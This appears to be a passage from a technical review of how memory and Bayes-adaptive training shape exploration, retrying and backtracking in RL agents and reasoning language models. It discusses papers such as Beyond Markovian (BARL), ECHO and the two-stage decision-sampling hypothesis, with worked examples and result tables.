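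When there are few training environments, memory can make an agent do worse in new ones. Zisselman and colleagues trained a recurrent agent on 128 mazes with invisible walls and an invisible goal. It solved 85% of them, but in new mazes it did about as well as an agent that moves at random. An agent with memory can bump into a few walls, work out which of the 128 mazes it is in, and follow the route it has learned for that one. This strategy is nearly Bayes-optimal if those 128 mazes are the only ones possible. Zisselman and colleagues also found that adding memory to their reward-trained Procgen agents lowered scores, so they gave it only to ExpGen's exploring policy.

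### How well agents with memory explore

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) supports the claim that an agent with memory can learn to explore without a special reward for it, but complicates the explanation. Its agent earned more reward than Thompson sampling on a bandit with three options. The agent did better when each environment recurred for longer, as expected if early exploration increases later reward. But agents trained to ignore all later episodes still explored, with little loss of performance. In the problem with options A and B, an agent that ignores the future has no reason to try B, so something other than the value of information must cause some of the exploration. The agents' choices were random at first and became more predictable with experience, much as in posterior sampling.

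The network can also store less if the hidden MDP stays fixed, because the order of past transitions then doesn't affect the belief. For the same reason, Bellman and Kalaba's controller needed only counts of ones and zeros. *MATE* (2026) converts each transition into a list of numbers and keeps only the running sum of these lists. If the lists are long enough, some network of this form represents the optimal policy, though training might not find it. This memory would be unsuitable if the environment changed during the run, because recent transitions would then matter more than older ones.

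Agents still struggle to explore over several episodes. *METTA* (2026) reports that an earlier agent with a transformer memory tended to explore in similar ways in successive episodes, and that a longer memory let its own agent cover more of a maze. Language-model agents have a similar problem. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) finds that training them over several attempts per task makes them visit more new states after a failure.

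Replacing remembered information is also harder than retaining it. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents had to reach a target that changed at random partway through the task, so they had to replace the old information with the new. The success rate was zero for every type of memory tested. On simpler versions, the LSTM, an older recurrent design, adapted to unfamiliar settings better than the newer designs.

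Memory can harm an agent that doesn't need it. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) uses pairs of games that differ only in whether the agent sees the full state. In the agents with memory, irrelevant past events affected value estimates and distorted the agents' choices. When the current state is enough, an optimal policy can ignore history, but a trained network has to learn to ignore it.

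The clearest measurement of what memory adds comes from offline learning. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) combine the approach of RL² with the idea that several hypotheses can fit the same data. Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment on the dataset and lets a recurrent agent practise in them, with no penalty for unfamiliar actions. Each practice run uses a single model throughout, as each simulation does in BAMCP, and stops when the models disagree too much. They then trained the same agent without its memory. The scores are averages over the tasks in each group, and 100 is roughly an expert's level.

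| Group of tasks | Whole history | Current state only |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and hopping robots (12) | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL, similar robots with narrower data (9) | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| Adroit, a robot arm handling objects (3) | 42.2 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze, a four-legged robot in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 1.3 |

Memory made little difference for the running robots but was essential in the mazes. The last two rows leave out tasks on which the method scored zero. Other design choices mattered more than memory for the D4RL robots, where ending the practice runs much earlier cut the score from 80.1 to 22.5. Even with memory, the agent averaged only 28.8 across all six AntMaze tasks, while the best conservative method that also learns a model scored 64.9. Ni and colleagues find that their approach does best with low-quality data, where a cautious agent has little good behaviour to copy, and worst with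 decent data that cover only a narrow range of behaviour.

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a position paper, argues that offline training should aim for policies that can still improve after deployment if they will keep interacting with the environment. One way to do this is to keep adjusting the network's weights. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates an agent's model of its environment during the test episode, so that the weights store what the agent has seen. In the largest version of the Memory Maze benchmark, this raised the reward per step of an existing agent, R2I, by 53.7% after 4,000 steps, and the benefit grew with the number of steps.

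## Language models that reason by trial and error

Like the game-playing agents, language models that solve mathematics problems train on a limited set of problems and are then given new ones. After reinforcement learning, their written reasoning often contains failed attempts, in which a model works towards an answer, generates a phrase such as "let me recheck", and starts again. The usual training doesn't reward restarting directly. The model generates several solutions to each problem, and each solution gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, then makes the choices in better-than-average solutions more likely and those in the others less likely.

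In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang and colleagues ask why such training would produce backtracking. If each training problem is a known MDP, the best policy writes a correct solution on the first attempt. Failed attempts during training help the model discover which solutions earn a reward, but at test time they only use up tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

Training leaves the model uncertain about the answer to a new problem. Suppose three answers seem possible, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model can check an answer by substituting it into an equation. If it commits to the most likely answer, it is right half the time, but it can find the correct one with at most two checks. The problem is then a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and a failed attempt is useful because it changes the model's belief about which answer is correct.

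### How BARL assigns rewards

Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a training algorithm called BARL, for Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning. It replaces the single reward at the end of a solution with a reward for each step of the reasoning:

1. Collect the correct answer and several plausible wrong ones. Each candidate answer stands for a hypothesis about the task, an MDP in which that answer earns the reward.
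2. After each reasoning step, measure how likely the model would be to give each candidate if it had to answer immediately. The change in a candidate's probability is the reward for the step under that hypothesis.
3. Give each hypothesis a belief weight that depends on the reasoning so far, and reduce the weight if its rewards don't match those of the correct answer.
4. Average the rewards using these weights, and train the model to increase the result.

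Suppose the correct answer is 12 and a plausible wrong one is 15. A reasoning step toward 15 raises that answer's probability from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers the probability of 12 from 0.4 to 0.3. A method that considered only the correct answer would give this step a reward of −0.1. Under the hypothesis that 15 is correct, the reward is 0.3. Suppose the two hypotheses start with equal weights and the penalty multiplies the wrong one's weight by e^(−0.4), where 0.4 is the gap between the two rewards. The normalized weights are then about 0.6 and 0.4, and the step's reward is 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06.

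BARL can therefore reward an attempt at a plausible wrong answer. Once the reasoning has made that answer implausible, continuing with it brings little reward, and switching to another candidate brings more. The response then looks like several attempts in a row. The model has to recognise the best attempt itself, whereas under the max@k objective the best attempt is picked for it afterwards.

The candidates, the weights and the comparison with the correct answer exist only during training. APE-V, the offline method described earlier, also gives its policy the current belief weights at test time. A model trained with BARL does not receive these weights, so it can adapt only by using its own text in ways it learned during training.

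### Repeating a token three times

Zhang and colleagues first tried BARL on a tiny task with three tokens, 0, 1 and 2. The prompt is one of these tokens, and the model earns a reward when it generates that token three times in a row within 29 steps. That is just enough steps to try all 27 three-token patterns, because every token from the third onwards completes a pattern and a well-chosen sequence repeats none.

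The models were trained on the prompts 0 and 1 and then tested on 2. The conventionally trained model learned to produce 000 and 111 and failed on the new prompt. The model trained with BARL did better because it had learned to try another pattern when the first ones received no reward.

This example clearly illustrates the argument about uncertainty, but it is also an easy case for it. With only two training prompts, memorising the answers is the simplest thing to learn, as it was for the recurrent agent that memorised 128 mazes. Success on the new prompt is also easy. A model that picks all 29 tokens at random produces 222 somewhere with a probability of about 52%. A model that always writes the same 29-token sequence containing all 27 patterns succeeds on every prompt without using the prompt or updating any belief, and needs to track only its position in the sequence. A model that had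 learned to copy its prompt would need three steps.

### Accuracy and length on mathematics problems

The main experiments used three language models and several sets of mathematics problems. The comparison included GRPO and a "progress reward" method, which rewards each reasoning step for bringing the model closer to the correct answer. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 58.4% accuracy with GRPO, 59.6% with the progress reward and 60.3% with BARL. The gains on the two larger models were also small, around one percentage point.

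Differences of this size are hard to draw conclusions from because scores vary between training runs that start from different random seeds. If that variation has a standard deviation of half a point and each method gets three runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.4. BARL's lead of 0.7 over the progress reward would then be less than two standard errors, though its lead of 1.9 over GRPO would be more than four. Zhang and colleagues also report the best checkpoint, the saved version of the model with the highest score. The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, and more so when a method's scores fluctuate more.

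Most of the 1.9-point improvement over GRPO also came from simply rewarding steps. The progress reward, which uses no alternative hypotheses, accounts for 1.2 points.

The reductions in length are much larger. BARL's responses used up to 39% fewer tokens than those of the progress-reward method and up to 50% fewer than GRPO's. This fits the theory, since a model that abandons a bad approach sooner would produce shorter responses. It isn't proof, because any reward for individual steps can discourage steps that achieve nothing, and a shorter response may just contain less repetition.

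To test whether ordinary training needs reasoning, Zhang and colleagues trained another model with GRPO but limited its responses to 32 tokens, which leaves room for little more than an answer. Its training accuracy still caught up with that of a model that could write at full length. The model could evidently earn its rewards by learning the answers to the training problems. This supports the claim that a high training reward doesn't require reflection, though ordinary training may still produce some.

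### Testing the theorem of an exponential gap

*Beyond Markovian* also proves that a Bayes-adaptive policy can do exponentially better than the best "Markovian" (that is, stationary) one. The proof uses a tree in which the agent goes left or right at each fork. A single prize is equally likely to be at any leaf. If the agent reaches a leaf without the prize, it starts again from the top.

Suppose the agent has four tries to find a prize that is equally likely to be at any of four leaves, each reached through two forks. A deterministic stationary policy makes the same turns on every try, so it visits one leaf four times and succeeds with probability 1/4. If the agent tosses a fair coin at every fork, it misses the prize on one try with probability 3/4 and on all four with probability (3/4)⁴ ≈ 0.32, so it succeeds with probability about 0.68 even though it has no memory. A deterministic policy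 with a clock can visit a different leaf on each try, so it is certain to succeed.

| Policy | 4 leaves, 4 tries | 1,024 leaves, 1,024 tries | 1,024 leaves, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same leaf every time | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Fair coin at every fork | 0.68 | 0.632 | 0.0097 |
| Visit the leaves in order | 1 | 1 | 0.0098 |

Only the first row shrinks exponentially relative to the last. With as many tries as leaves, the coin-tosser's chance of success tends to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, as the tree grows. With any number of tries, it is at least 63% of an orderly search's chance. With no limit on tries, the coin-tosser needs about twice as many on average as the orderly agent.

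The proof fails for randomised policies at the step that sets f(s_L) = f(s)p_s, where s_L is the left branch below the fork s and p_s is the probability that the policy turns left there. This equation holds for a single descent, and for repeated descents if p_s is always 0 or 1, because every descent is then the same. But an agent that tosses a coin at the first fork goes left at least once in four tries with probability 15/16, not 1/2. The proof needs the probabilities of reaching each leaf at least once to add up to 1, and with repeated random descents they no longer do.

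The theorem therefore covers only deterministic stationary policies, not randomised ones or Markov policies that may use the time step. This matters for language models, which normally draw each token at random from the probabilities they compute. The first version of the paper describes ordinary reinforcement learning as a search for an optimal deterministic policy, which matches its proof. The abstract of the published version (2026) no longer includes the word "deterministic".

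Some other tasks do have an exponential gap against randomised policies. In *ECHO*, Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) compare agents that use their belief with "belief-agnostic" agents, whose choices depend only on the visible state of the task. For every d, they construct a task with d turns in which an agent that uses its belief always succeeds and a belief-agnostic agent succeeds with probability at most 2^(1−d).

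The construction reveals one bit at a time. In a simple task of this type, an agent receives a hint, "left" or "right", on each turn and must follow it on the next, and a single mistake ends the task. The hints are as unpredictable as fair coin tosses, and the visible state doesn't include them. If the task has d turns, an agent that ignores the hints is right half the time on each of the d − 1 turns after the first, however it randomises. With 11 turns, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Randomising helped on the tree because the agent could try again after a mistake, which it can't do here.

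The gap exists only because the visible state leaves out the hint. If the state included the latest hint, a stationary policy would succeed every time.

### What counts as the state of a language model

A language model computes the probabilities of its next token from its context, the prompt and everything it has generated so far. If the state is the whole context, it contains every earlier attempt. The context gets longer with each token, so no state occurs twice in a response, and the model can act differently after its first failure than at the start. Any rule that uses the history is then also a stationary policy. A model searching the tree could visit the leaves in order by reading which ones it had already listed.

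Under this definition, a history could add only rewards to the state. A model solving a mathematics problem receives no rewards while reasoning, and none at all at test time. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues write the history as the state when they derive BARL. BARL and GRPO therefore search the same set of policies, but differ in which of those policies they reward.

The claim about backtracking relies on a narrower idea of the state, closer to a position in the problem. Suppose a model tries to factorise an equation, gets stuck and returns to the original equation. It is back at the same position, but its context now contains more text. Zhang and colleagues separate state from history in a footnote, and write in the published abstract that a policy that depends on the history only through the state has "no incentive to enrich identical states with additional context". In a known MDP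 that is correct, because leaving a position and returning to it can't improve on the best policy from that position.

But an actual language model's input includes its failed attempt, so it can use more than the current position. Whether it learns to do so depends on what training rewards, and ordinary training rewards it until the model solves every training problem at the first attempt. Suppose a model's first attempt is right 60% of the time, and it detects half of its wrong answers and never rejects a right one. If it starts again whenever it detects a mistake, its accuracy rises from 60% to 0.6/(1 − 0.2) = 75%. GRPO reinforces whatever produced the extra correct answers, including starting again.

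The size and variety of the training set therefore matter a great deal. A language model that constantly trains on unfamiliar problems has the same kind of objective as RL², even if the algorithm is GRPO and isn't described in terms of beliefs. If the training set is small enough to memorise, the model has the incentive that Zhang and colleagues describe. BARL's wrong candidates restore some of the uncertainty that disappears when the model memorises the problems.

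There is also a difficulty with calling this a belief. In a POMDP, the agent's beliefs change because of signals from the environment, and its own choices provide no evidence. When a model reasons about a mathematics problem without outside help, everything it adds to its context is its own choice. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from this text, because the problem statement already determines the answer. A real model, however, may be unsure whether 221 is prime until it has written out that 13 × 17 = 221. The Bayes-adaptive MDP does not represent uncertainty about the result of a calculation, so it fits mathematical reasoning only by analogy. It fits better when a model can run a program, search the web or ask somebody a question.

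### Retrying without a memory

Another explanation of why ordinary training produces useful retrying needs no beliefs about the task. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, divide a model's behaviour into sampling an answer and deciding whether to stop or try again. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, c the probability that the model stops after a correct attempt, and w the probability that it tries again after a wrong one. Its final accuracy is

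pc / (1 − [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)w])

where the expression in square brackets is the probability of another attempt. If p = 0.2 and the model never rejects a correct answer, its accuracy is 20% when w = 0, and 33% when it rejects half of its wrong answers.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on products of four-digit and five-digit numbers, then tested it on products of a three-digit number and numbers of other lengths. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate written solutions that included mistakes and corrections.

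| Digits | Reinforcement learning | Imitating solutions with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 5 | 92% | 94% |
| 3 × 6 | 90% | 49% |
| 3 × 7 | 72% | 4% |
| 3 × 8 | 53% | 1% |
| 3 × 9 | 34% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 100 problems, so those near 50% are uncertain by up to about ten percentage points, but the gaps are far larger. Both models' first attempts were much less accurate on the harder products. The model trained with reinforcement learning still rejected between 40% and 60% of its wrong answers, whereas the imitating model rejected almost none on the hardest products and repeated its first answer.

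The formula assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. In Zhao and colleagues' model, the state contains the question and the current attempt but no earlier ones. The policy is stationary and randomised, like tossing a coin at every fork of the tree. The formula closely predicted the trained model's accuracy. At least in multiplication, then, a model can gain a great deal from trial and error without keeping track of which answers have failed, as long as it can recognise a wrong answer.

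To explain why imitation fails, Zhao and colleagues compare how each kind of training spreads its corrections. A reward for the final answer applies equally to the attempts and to the decisions between them. Many algorithms also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and this penalty adds up over tokens. An attempt can take hundreds of tokens, while the decision to stop counts as one, so the penalty limits changes to the attempts far more than changes to the decisions. They argue that imitation behaves like this penalty with no reward to balance it. The two are similar but not exactly equivalent, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theory.

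Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which Kang and colleagues varied the share of training examples where a correction turns a wrong answer into a right one. Whether the share was 0%, 50% or 100%, the trained models corrected only about 4% to 6% of their wrong answers. Training on the examples with the most reflection raised accuracy by about four points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. Phrases such as "let me recheck" are therefore poor evidence that a model is exploring.

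Retrying can also be a temporary aid in training. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model attempts a task, receives feedback, writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. Reinforcement learning trains both attempts and the reflection. The model then learns to produce its successful second attempts directly from the original task, so that the improvement remains after deployment, when nobody prompts it to reflect. This suits tasks where the input determines the right response, and it moves the model towards the policy that Zhang and colleagues expect in a known MDP. Where the right response depends on something the model can find out only by trying, no single second attempt is worth memorising.

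### Giving credit for each question

In the tasks that Nath and colleagues study, the model does receive outside evidence, and the belief argument applies exactly, so some optimal policy uses only the visible state, the belief and the time. They consider the existence of such a policy the easy part and focus on whether the training signal can teach a model to use its belief.

The main test is a guessing game. A program picks a number from 1 to 100, and the model asks about the number's properties, such as whether it is even. Another language model answers truthfully. The model must send each question to one of five clue-holders, each of which handles certain kinds of question. Since every number is equally likely at the start, the belief gives equal probability to every number that fits all the answers so far and zero to the rest.

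The main reward for a question is the fraction of the list that it eliminates. If the numbers 1 to 10 remain, asking whether the number is even gives a reward of 0.5. Asking again gives no reward, because the belief already includes the answer. A question that splits the list into shares q and 1 − q eliminates a fraction 2q(1 − q) on average, so the best question halves the list. Halving the list seven times is enough to identify one number out of 100.

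GRPO adds up the rewards of a whole game and gives every question in it the same credit. ECHO compares each question's reward with the rewards that other games earned on the same turn. Nath and colleagues prove that if games with equal totals contain questions of different value, no formula based on a game's total can recover the value of each question. The best such a formula can do is give all games with that total the same average credit.

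This limits how much a method can learn from one game. Over many games, a good question still leads to higher totals than a poor one asked in the same situation, so a method based on totals makes adjustments that are noisy but right on average. The theorem is a reason to expect GRPO to learn slowly, but not to expect a worse policy after unlimited training.

The difference in learning speed was large. Nath and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using each method and three random seeds, and averaged the results over the last 100 training steps:

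| Measure | GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|
| Games solved | 17.1% | 66.1% |
| Numbers eliminated per turn | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Repeated questions | 2.31% | 0.26% |
| Average length of a game in turns | 9.1 | 7.7 |

The 49-point gap was consistent across seeds, which makes it much stronger evidence about a training method than BARL's gain of about a point. The evidence is also narrower, because the two models differed only in the credit assigned to each question. The prompt lists the remaining numbers and all earlier questions, so both models were given the belief, and neither was belief-agnostic in the sense of the theorem about d turns.

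ECHO also credits a question only for its effect one turn ahead. A question that eliminates few numbers now but allows a much better one later earns little, whereas the Bellman equation for the belief MDP would include that later benefit. This does no obvious harm in a game where halving the list is a good plan throughout, but it could do harm in a task like the one with the signpost, where the most useful first action earns nothing by itself. Choosing the right clue-holder was the part of the game the model learned least well.

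In a separate evaluation, the trained model solved 45.3% of games and wrote out explicit reasoning on only 0.9% of its turns. GPT-4o, a much larger model, solved 25.3% when Nath and colleagues prompted it to reason on nearly every turn. The smaller model adapted through its choice of questions.
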